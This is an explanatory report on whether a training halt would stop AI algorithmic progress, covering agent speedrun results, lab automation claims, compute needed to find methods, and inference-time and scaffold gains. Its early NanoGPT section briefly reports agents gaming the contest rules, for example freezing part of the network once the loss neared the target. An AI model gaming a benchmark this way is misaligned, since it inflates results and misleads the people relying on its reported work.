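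The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, which accounted for 50–60% of the gain. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster version of the code that feeds text to the chips, which gained about 0.4%. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain from dividing time better between the stages of training, a modest change of method. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs" and unlikely to help with other models. Some changes exploited the rules, including one that froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target.

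METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had a minimal effect on NanoGPT progress. It did not test people working with agents, who might achieve more together than either would alone. It also could not rule out that developers had trained their models on this contest. In an earlier trial that started from a 2024 record, the models remembered and applied improvements that people had published after that record. METR therefore started its main runs from a much newer record, and no model showed any knowledge of later ones.

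### Newer models on the same small network

A related track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change the optimiser, the schedules, the starting weights and some settings, but faster code does not improve their score. This track is therefore a better guide than the timed one to whether agents can improve training methods.

In May 2026, the company Prime Intellect had two coding agents (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.7) attempt the nanogpt speedrun. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports that the agents launched about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and used about 14,000 chip-hours. They reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Individuals can also run many experiments with agents. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the independent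 researcher Andrej Karpathy had agents run 700 experiments in two days, and that the project yielded faster training for nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2.

By August the human record on the step-counting track was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports a larger test of 153 runs across 18 models, the closest to a repeat of METR's experiment with newer models. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. It started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and had information that a better method existed, but no description of that method. To claim a record, it had to train the model eight times on fixed random seeds.

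| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record | Steps after 24 hours | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, with Prime Agent | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3,180 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 6.1 days |
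| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

The improvement over the two best models METR tested, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, is large. The exact order of the models is less reliable, because two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after a day, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Prime Intellect also extended only the runs that looked promising, so Fable 5 had three times as long as Opus 5.

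Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and the better models experimented more carefully. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. Opus 5 retried a setting after other changes and found that adjusting it now helped. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms from its earlier record after a newer change made them useless. Weaker models often dropped ideas because of a single unlucky run or their own bugs.

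No run produced a fundamentally new method, and everything in the winning recipes resembled published work. Fable 5's recipe needs 17% fewer steps than the baseline, but a laboratory that already had the 2,600-step recipe would gain nothing from it. Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and couldn't tell whether it came from the contest or from a limit on what the models can do. The agents had only days and no access to papers, whereas people had months and the whole literature to reach 2,600 steps. Agents also fell short of human progress in Intology's test on the speedrun, where they recovered less than 10% of five months of it in about 2.7 days without internet access.

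GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, may mark a further jump. It is the first public model to reach OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement. In one of the company's tests, the model has to cut the time needed to train a small language model, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls its result a huge jump. The test is OpenAI's own, and because it measures time, a high score could come from faster code as well as from better methods.

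### Gains on the laboratories' own code

The best-known result on production systems comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests keep the versions that score best. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made an important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The company also reported a speed-up of up to 32.5% for a kernel that computes attention, the operation a model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Both gains are faster implementations that AlphaEvolve found by timing kernels, without training experiments.

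As the drop from 23% to 1% shows, most of a gain in one component can disappear in the whole system. A speed-up can also be large because the starting code was inefficient, as in Anthropic's training-code task. Models are given a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and asked to make it run faster, which involves launching very small training runs. Anthropic reports that the speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. The models became much better at optimising code, but a 52-fold gain is possible only if about 98% of the original program's running time was unnecessary. In the speedrun, where dozens of people had already removed most of the waste, the best agent in METR's test gained 1.5%.

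### Where the ideas inside laboratories come from

The companies also report how much of their research is done by agents. Anthropic's figure for August was 26%, but this doesn't show whether Claude thought of anything new. OpenAI said in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning.

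OpenAI later reported how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 35% of assignments to launch one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. All of these figures are estimates by OpenAI, which sells the agents. OpenAI also warns that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

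OpenAI asked its researchers where the ideas behind two of its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea, though models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

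This is the best evidence so far that agents can contribute to a new method at the frontier, but it is thin. It rests on a few people's recollections, and in both cases a researcher was working with the agent. OpenAI also put these ideas through its normal research process, which used far larger training experiments than a strict halt would permit. Still, within a few months the reported contribution of agents in one important area had gone from "none" to "some", and one pre-training researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of agents for long.

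Agent working time per researcher at OpenAI grew 11-fold between May and October, but the pace of model progress has not yet risen to match. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured frontier progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two measures differ in method and period, so even this small gap is uncertain. Newly found methods take time to reach a finished model, so a larger effect could still appear.

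### Research with no score to chase

An agent in a speedrun can measure how well it is doing at any time, which isn't possible in most research. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, from Princeton, Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted by other researchers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with an extra run on GPT-5.6 Sol as a check. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for chips and access to the open web, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results as if reviewing them for a conference.

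The agents did all the engineering, from reading the literature and setting up the machines to running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer found the experiments bizarre and thought the conclusions came from choices made after the fact. The agents had trouble deciding which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and recognising when an approach was not working. Their own automated reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly carried on in the same direction.

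More money might not have helped, since the runs ended with only $1,130 and $1,235 spent, and one agent stopped seven hours early. Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who have answered a question themselves may judge a different answer harshly. But the failures match what OpenAI's researchers report. TechRadar lists research judgment and experiment planning among the agents' remaining weaknesses. If a halt allowed small experiments, agents could run a great many tests, but people would still have to decide what was worth testing.

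### Working without a training run

Agents can do some research on training methods without training a language model. Agents on the step-counting track, for example, simulated a new optimiser on artificial data or worked out its best settings numerically before launching a run. *Prime Agent* (2026), which describes the scaffold that Prime Intellect used for some of its tests, counted these side experiments. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many per training run with the Prime Agent scaffold as with Claude Code, so the scaffold affects how much of this work an agent does.

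One such experiment by Kimi K3 succeeded in simulation but did not improve real training. Muon adjusts each update to the weights so that all its directions have about the same strength, ideally exactly 1. With the standard settings, the strengths varied between 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 found settings that kept them between 0.9991 and 1.0009, but when it trained the language model with them, the final loss was slightly worse. The same thing happened when GPT-5.6 Sol tried two mathematically cleaner versions of the optimiser. Simulation was more useful for finding faults. Kimi K3 used a toy problem to repair a broken optimiser, which cut the loss in real training from 4.79 to 3.57, though Muon's loss was still much lower, at about 3.31.

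Agents that work on data instead of optimisers also need new training runs. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents try to improve small models by choosing their training data. At the start of each of five rounds, the agent receives new scores for models trained on its latest selection, with up to 15 million tokens a round. A ban on all training would therefore stop the testing of datasets as well as optimisers.

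An agent can measure a kernel's speed without changing any weights, so AlphaEvolve's method and GPT-5.6 Sol's kernel rewriting would both remain available under such a ban. But OpenAI reports that its agents succeed unaided at writing inference and serving code only 25% of the time, the lowest of the rates it highlights. Under the strictest ban, the research that could still bring immediate gains is therefore work that agents often can't finish without help.

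## How much computing it takes to find and confirm a better method

An agent that thinks of a new optimiser has to train networks with it to find out whether it works better, because no theory predicts a network's final loss from its design. The larger those networks have to be, the more a ban on large runs would slow the search for better methods.

Researchers express the benefit of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 2x at 10^20 FLOP means the new method needs 5 × 10^19 FLOP to reach the same loss the old method reaches with 10^20. The gain may be different at other scales.

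### How a small test can mislead

Some errors come from careless testing, such as trusting one lucky run or comparing a new method with a badly tuned old one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SGD, an older optimiser that researchers long considered much worse than Adam for training Transformers. Later work found that the gap is very small with the right settings.

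A harder problem is that some improvements only help in large training runs. The best-known case concerns how to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended, based on fairly small experiments, that most of any increase go to a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model and text should grow together, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. A formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues gives no efficiency gain from this correction at 10^19 FLOP, a gain of about 1.2x at 10^20 and about 7x at 10^23. A laboratory limited to runs of 10^19 FLOP would have had no practical reason to notice the mistake.

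Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of his models, but also to two mistakes in his method. He didn't count all of the models' weights, and he used a warm-up period of fixed length. More careful small experiments might have got the answer right.

Small tests can also overstate how well a method will work at larger scale. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering (discarding low-quality text before training). Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but the benefit shrank as compute grew, and with enough compute it was best not to filter.

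### What the methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing researchers had used to develop methods that developers later adopted. He catalogued 36 innovations in the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models on which they built. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP used to train every model for the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips. Training all the models for the original Transformer paper, for instance, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do that in a little over a day.

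Nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors only had to run a few steps and check that the results matched. Some still needed a lot of hardware. One technique for splitting a model across machines required the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s, because it can't be tested on a small cluster.

Barnett found that capping compute at roughly the amount used to train GPT-2, about 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The table shows how many entries in his appendix fall under various limits, with a separate count for the eight from 2024, the last year he covered.

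| Limit on total FLOP for one innovation | Innovations within the limit (of 36) | Innovations from 2024 within the limit (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 | 0 |
| 10^21 | 18 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 8 |

The last column makes his conclusion look less secure. A cap of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed half of the innovations in the catalogue but none of the latest ones. Excluding innovations that took almost no compute, the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

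The growth in compute use doesn't prove that researchers need more of it, though. Researchers with a large cluster will use it, and Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. It's hard to tell from published papers how much of the 10^23 FLOP used to develop a recent method was necessary.

Other gaps in the data make the compute requirements look too low. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed ideas and most of the later work that checked a method at larger sizes. If nine ideas in ten fail and a failure uses as much compute as a success, the true requirement is ten times higher, and a cap of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed 14 innovations instead of 18. The hardware figure is even weaker, because Barnett couldn't determine the hardware for 13 of the 36 innovations, including ten of the twelve that took more than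 10^22 FLOP. His catalogue also omits post-training and everything that closed laboratories keep secret.

The two caps differ more than they seem to. Eight H100s at 40% of top speed perform 10^21 FLOP in under four days, so a researcher with that machine could do about eight times as much in a month. An innovation that required 10^24 FLOP would take the same machine about ten years.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

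Barnett's catalogue counts the Transformer as no more important than a small change to how a network rescales its numbers. Gundlach and colleagues instead measured how much each improvement helped. They began with ablations on a network with 3.6 million weights, replacing one part at a time with an older version to see how much performance fell. The modern activation function gave a gain of 1.17x, the modern way of encoding word order 1.44x, a better placement of the rescaling step 1.87x, and Adam 1.67x over SGD. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made less than a 5% difference.

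Multiplying these separate gains overstates their combined effect. The full modern network was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, but multiplying the gains would have given 21.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues think the parts of a design are suited to one another, so that removing one from a modern network does more harm than adding it originally did good. A laboratory that collected promising methods during a halt would likewise overestimate their combined effect if it multiplied their separate gains.

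The total gain at small sizes came to 76x, even with generous allowances from other papers for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token). Ho and his Epoch AI colleagues had estimated a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. To find the rest of the gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted curves to the results. The part of the loss that training can remove was 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where *C* is training compute.

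The Transformer's gain, *f*, is the factor for which a Transformer trained with *C*/*f* compute matches the loss of an LSTM trained with *C*. Setting the two losses equal shows that *f* grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute almost doubles the gain. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9x to 29x as the target loss was lowered, and the curves imply about 77x at the size of typical runs in 2017.

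Extrapolating to the size of typical runs in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives 352x for the switch to the Transformer, 3.7x for the Chinchilla correction and only 2.6x for everything else included. The product is about 3,360x, and the first two changes, which are scale-dependent, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. MIT FutureTech, where most of the team works, gave the share as 91% for the first version of the paper, which extrapolated to larger runs.

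Much of this rests on extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho criticizes extending the results over five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues show that if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust to these adjustments than any particular total.

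The study also explains how a field can seem to progress without discovering anything. If laboratories train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer each year with a larger budget, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer doesn't rise, because the gain over that baseline is a constant 2x under the study's assumptions. A limit on the size of training runs would immediately stop the gains measured against the LSTM.

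### A method worth 2x at 10^20 FLOP and 10x at 10^25

If a new method's gain grows smoothly from 2x at 10^20 FLOP to 10x at 10^25 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.38.

| Compute the old method needs (FLOP) | Gain | Compute the new method needs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.05x | 9.5 × 10^17 |
| 10^20 | 2x | 5 × 10^19 |
| 10^22 | 3.8x | 2.6 × 10^21 |
| 10^25 | 10x | 10^24 |

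A laboratory that tested the method only at 10^18 FLOP would see a gain of 5% and might well dismiss it as noise. If it tested only at 10^20 FLOP, it would recognize that the method was good but underestimate its gain by a factor of five. A cap on training runs at 10^24 FLOP would be much weaker than it looked, because this method alone would let a laboratory match results that used to take 10^25 FLOP.

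Researchers can do better by testing at several sizes and extending the trend. Suppose a laboratory measures the gain at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and each measurement could be 20% too high or too low. Extending the trend to 10^25 FLOP gives a gain between about 3x and 33x. If the larger test is at 10^22 instead, the range narrows to between about 6x and 16x. In either case the laboratory knows that the method is an improvement. Using more compute mostly helps it estimate the size of the gain, provided the trend stays smooth.

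### Whether small tests can find such methods

Laboratories may have found scale-dependent methods largely because they were scaling up. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method's benefit can be modest or even negative at small sizes, which would make limits on compute an obstacle to discovering methods as well as using them. If so, Barnett's list of innovations that needed little compute makes research under a cap look easier than it would be, because the list covers a period when labs could count on a larger run to follow.

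Forethought compares two pictures of how discovery works. In the first, researchers draw from a fixed pool of ideas whose value doesn't depend on scale. Larger experiments are no more likely to reveal a good idea, and an idea found two years late is worth as much as it would have been on time. In the second, larger runs make new pools of ideas available, and an idea found late is worth more when it arrives because laboratories can immediately apply it to larger runs.

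Forethought estimates that progress would have been about half as fast without larger runs. It bases this on the first version of the MIT paper, which implies a gain of 21,400x between 2017 and 2025, against 155x at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. Gains may depend on scale more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed in that paper. They treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2x gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute. The estimates are 7x at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20x at only 10^20 FLOP in the other, so the size of the effect is far from settled. In the second picture, a cap would prevent a lot of progress while it lasted but leave pools of ideas to explore afterwards.

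In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided well-known methods into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at all sizes, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large runs. From published results, they estimated gains for three compute-dependent methods: 20x to 50x for the Transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts designs and about 5x to 7x for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others. They estimated a gain of less than 2x in FLOP for each compute-independent method. They concluded that hardware restrictions would slow progress, especially the largest advances, but would not stop it.

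They checked the idea by training two small networks with each method for a fixed number of steps:

| Method | Their classification | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
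| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The results support the classification only loosely. Gains from the methods classed as independent roughly halved when the network doubled in size, while the methods classed as dependent went from harmful to about neutral and never showed a benefit. One entry looks wrong, because the best loss that Sanderson and colleagues report for sparse attention in the larger network is lower than the baseline's, which by their own definition should mean a gain above 1. Multi-query attention is also an odd test case, because its purpose is to save memory when a model is running, and researchers can calculate that saving without training anything.

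The history of these methods suggests that discovering them can take little compute, even when their benefits are greatest in large runs. Sanderson and colleagues note that researchers may first identify a compute-dependent method in small experiments. By their estimate, the Transformer was already 20 to 50 times better in its original paper, which used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so researchers could see the improvement without a large run. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from runs that used at most a thousandth of its compute.

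The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues provide further evidence. They took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and used at most about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which was enough to measure how the Transformer's advantage grows. But the researchers already knew which design had won, whereas a laboratory under a halt would have to pick the winner from hundreds of candidates. The Transformer is also an unusually easy case, because the largest advances are the easiest to notice. The Chinchilla correction took about 10^23 FLOP and did not show up in the smallest runs. Most future methods will probably fall between these two cases.

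Improvements in data are easier to test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small networks with various combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0x gain on a set of fairly easy benchmarks, and the newer recipes gave 3.7x. Together they gave about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year, well below the 44x that multiplying the separate gains would give. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could make this kind of progress simply by training on different data and seeing what works.

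But their networks were tiny, and they warn that carefully selecting training text may matter less for large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly for making large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small test wouldn't reveal that benefit, because small runs seldom have those problems.

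### Replacing chips with researchers

More researchers might make up for a lack of large tests by designing better small ones and choosing ideas more carefully. Cunningham and colleagues treat labour and several uses of compute, including experiments, as separate possible bottlenecks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, adding researchers can keep making up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers are added.

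A small example shows how much this matters. Let research effort depend equally on compute *K* and labour *L*, through the standard formula (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. Start with one unit of each, keep compute fixed and add labour:

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
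| 0.5 | 1.98x | 2.00x |
| 1 | 10x | 100x |
| 2 | 30x | 2,550x |

With σ at 0.5, a laboratory could replace a hundred researchers with ten thousand and gain almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how companies responded to prices. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with σ = 2 uses four times as much compute per researcher, while one with σ = 0.5 uses only 41% more. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

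Their first model uses the raw amount of research compute and gives σ = 2.58, so researchers and compute are good substitutes. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and laboratories bought so much more of it that labour's share of the cost fell. In their second model, they assume that the number of experiments near the frontier matters, so they divide research compute by the compute used for training. This gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In this model the price of an experiment rose faster than wages because frontier runs were growing so quickly, yet labour's share still fell.

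The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation appears to fit so well. They acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

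The first estimate isn't reliable either. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line. If the first model were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The staff numbers include people who work on products, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. The study also assumes that AI systems did no research before 2025, so it provides no evidence on how well AI labour replaces compute. An experiment that gave similar teams different amounts of computing and compared their discoveries would help. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials.

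In the online debate over the findings of Sanderson and colleagues, one critic guessed that a general fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with a fixed group of human researchers. The critic's guess was about 3.5 times slower if AI systems did all the research, because the chips would then run both the experiments and the researchers. If the speed of progress follows a power of compute, these guesses imply exponents of about 0.43 and 0.78.

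The guess applies to export controls and other limits on the number of chips. A rule against large training runs would leave the chips in place and might free some for more small experiments. The slowdown would then come from the lack of large tests, and nobody has even a rough estimate of how big it would be.

### What research each restriction would leave

If no training at all were allowed, engineers could still test faster ways of doing equivalent arithmetic, a category that includes 13 of Barnett's 36 innovations. (For methods that speed up training, even a few trial steps on a throwaway network might break a strict rule.) None of the 13 makes a model learn more from each operation, though some, such as FlashAttention, also make existing models cheaper to run. Agents could also reanalyse the records of past runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of the Chinchilla correction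 from published formulas, without training anything for that part of the study. But the agents couldn't tell which of the new methods they proposed worked.

If the rule allowed only small experiments, much would depend on the limit it set. With 10^19 FLOP per run, laboratories could compare datasets, find large improvements to network design and reject most bad ideas. With a total of 10^23 FLOP per project, they could have developed 29 of Barnett's 36 innovations. They would have more trouble with methods whose benefits appear mainly at large sizes. By the end of a halt, they might have a long list of candidate methods with uncertain gains, some of which would fail or interfere with one another in the first large run. The resulting overhang could be large, but even the laboratories would not know its size.

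Reinforcement learning is a special problem for this kind of rule. Forethought notes that it works poorly on small models, which usually succeed at a task too rarely to learn from their successes. So researchers would want to experiment on an existing frontier model, and even a short experiment produces a new set of frontier weights. Whoever writes the rule would have to decide whether that counts as training a new model.

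*Training below the threshold.* A limit of 10^26 FLOP per model would hardly interfere with research on methods. The most expensive innovation in Barnett's catalogue took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP across all its published experiments, about 1/260 of that limit. If his projection for 2028 is right and growth continues at the same rate, the median innovation would not reach 10^26 FLOP until about 2033. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, the figure in MIRI's proposed agreement, could begin to interfere around 2028, or later if researchers split the work into many smaller runs. Under either limit, laboratories could confirm each method at the largest size allowed, so they would not have to rely on extrapolation. They would lose the gains from applying known methods to ever larger runs.

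## How far a model can improve without retraining

If all training stopped, laboratories could still get better results from their existing models. They could let a model reason for longer, run it many times and keep the best answer, improve its scaffold, or make it cheaper to run. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that these methods can bring large gains, especially where the starting set-up was poor, but that the gains shrink as spending grows.

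### How a system improves while its weights stay fixed

Each step a reasoning model writes becomes part of its input, so the model can split a problem into parts, check a result and start again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds five points, adding another five requires a total of 100,000 tokens. Past some length, extra steps can introduce errors into an answer that was already right.

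If a model attempts a task *k* times and each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Extra attempts help most with problems that a model can sometimes solve, but someone or some program also has to recognise the right answer. A program can time a kernel, but no program can determine which of 100 research plans is best. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that difficulty picking the right answer limited the benefit of parallel attempts.

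A scaffold's tools and notes extend what a model can do in a single run. When the text grows too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold can replace the older part with a summary. Notes also carry lessons from one task to the next, although the model has to reread them each time.

Some improvements that people describe as inference gains do need training:

| Improvement | What changes | Does it need new training? |
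|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Tokens per answer | No, though earlier reinforcement learning taught the skill |
| Many attempts | Number of runs | Not if a program checks the answers; a learned checker needs training |
| Tools, notes and summaries | Software and text | No, though training can improve how a model uses them |
| Optimised prompts and scaffolds | Text and code | No |
| Faster kernels | Low-level code | No |
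| Draft models | A second, smaller network | Yes |
| Test-time training | The model's weights, during a task | Yes |
| Distillation | The weights of the model that learns | Yes |

Developers can improve some skills either with or without training. For example, *Context Language Models* (2026) describes models that edit their own working text. Developers can improve this editing with written instructions, which a ban on training would allow, or with reinforcement learning, which it would forbid.

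### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own code. They started with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. The model inside it, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was not retrained. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code.

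After about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, and having it make several attempts and use a model to choose between them. In a control run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off.

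The best SWE-bench agent also improved the scores of other models, raising OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% to 33% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5%. Claude's gain was so large partly because it started low, scoring no higher with the original agent than its predecessor had.

A later system lets an agent learn from comparisons, such as one between its own failed run and a successful run by an agent from another branch of the archive. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran it for 200 evaluations with a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then froze the resulting scaffolds and tested them elsewhere.

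| Where the scaffold evolved | Where it was tested | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Qwen | Same | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench, with Qwen | SWE-bench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Qwen | SWE-bench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot, with Qwen | Same | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot, with Qwen | SWE-bench Pro, with Qwen | 16.7% | 26.7% |

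The SWE-bench scores come from only 60 tasks, so the first gain is six extra tasks solved. The experiment also included few repeat runs. Gains on one benchmark may not transfer to another. A scaffold that an earlier method had evolved on Polyglot did slightly worse on SWE-bench Pro than the original.

### Prompts in place of reinforcement learning

Rewriting a prompt is simpler than rewriting a program. In *GEPA* (2025), a model reads the records of its attempts, describes what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. The method keeps the prompts that do best on each example, so that the search doesn't settle too early on a single prompt. The paper compares GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that had 24,000 attempts to learn from. On Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA scored 6% higher on average over six tasks and needed as little as a thirty-fifth of the attempts. This shows that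 rewriting prompts can work better than updating weights when attempts are scarce, but not that it would still do so against a much longer training run.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) tested GEPA with a stronger model, Kimi K2.7, on a shape-packing problem. GEPA produced the best early solutions, but an ordinary coding agent running the same model caught up after about a million tokens.

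### The Infinity Machine

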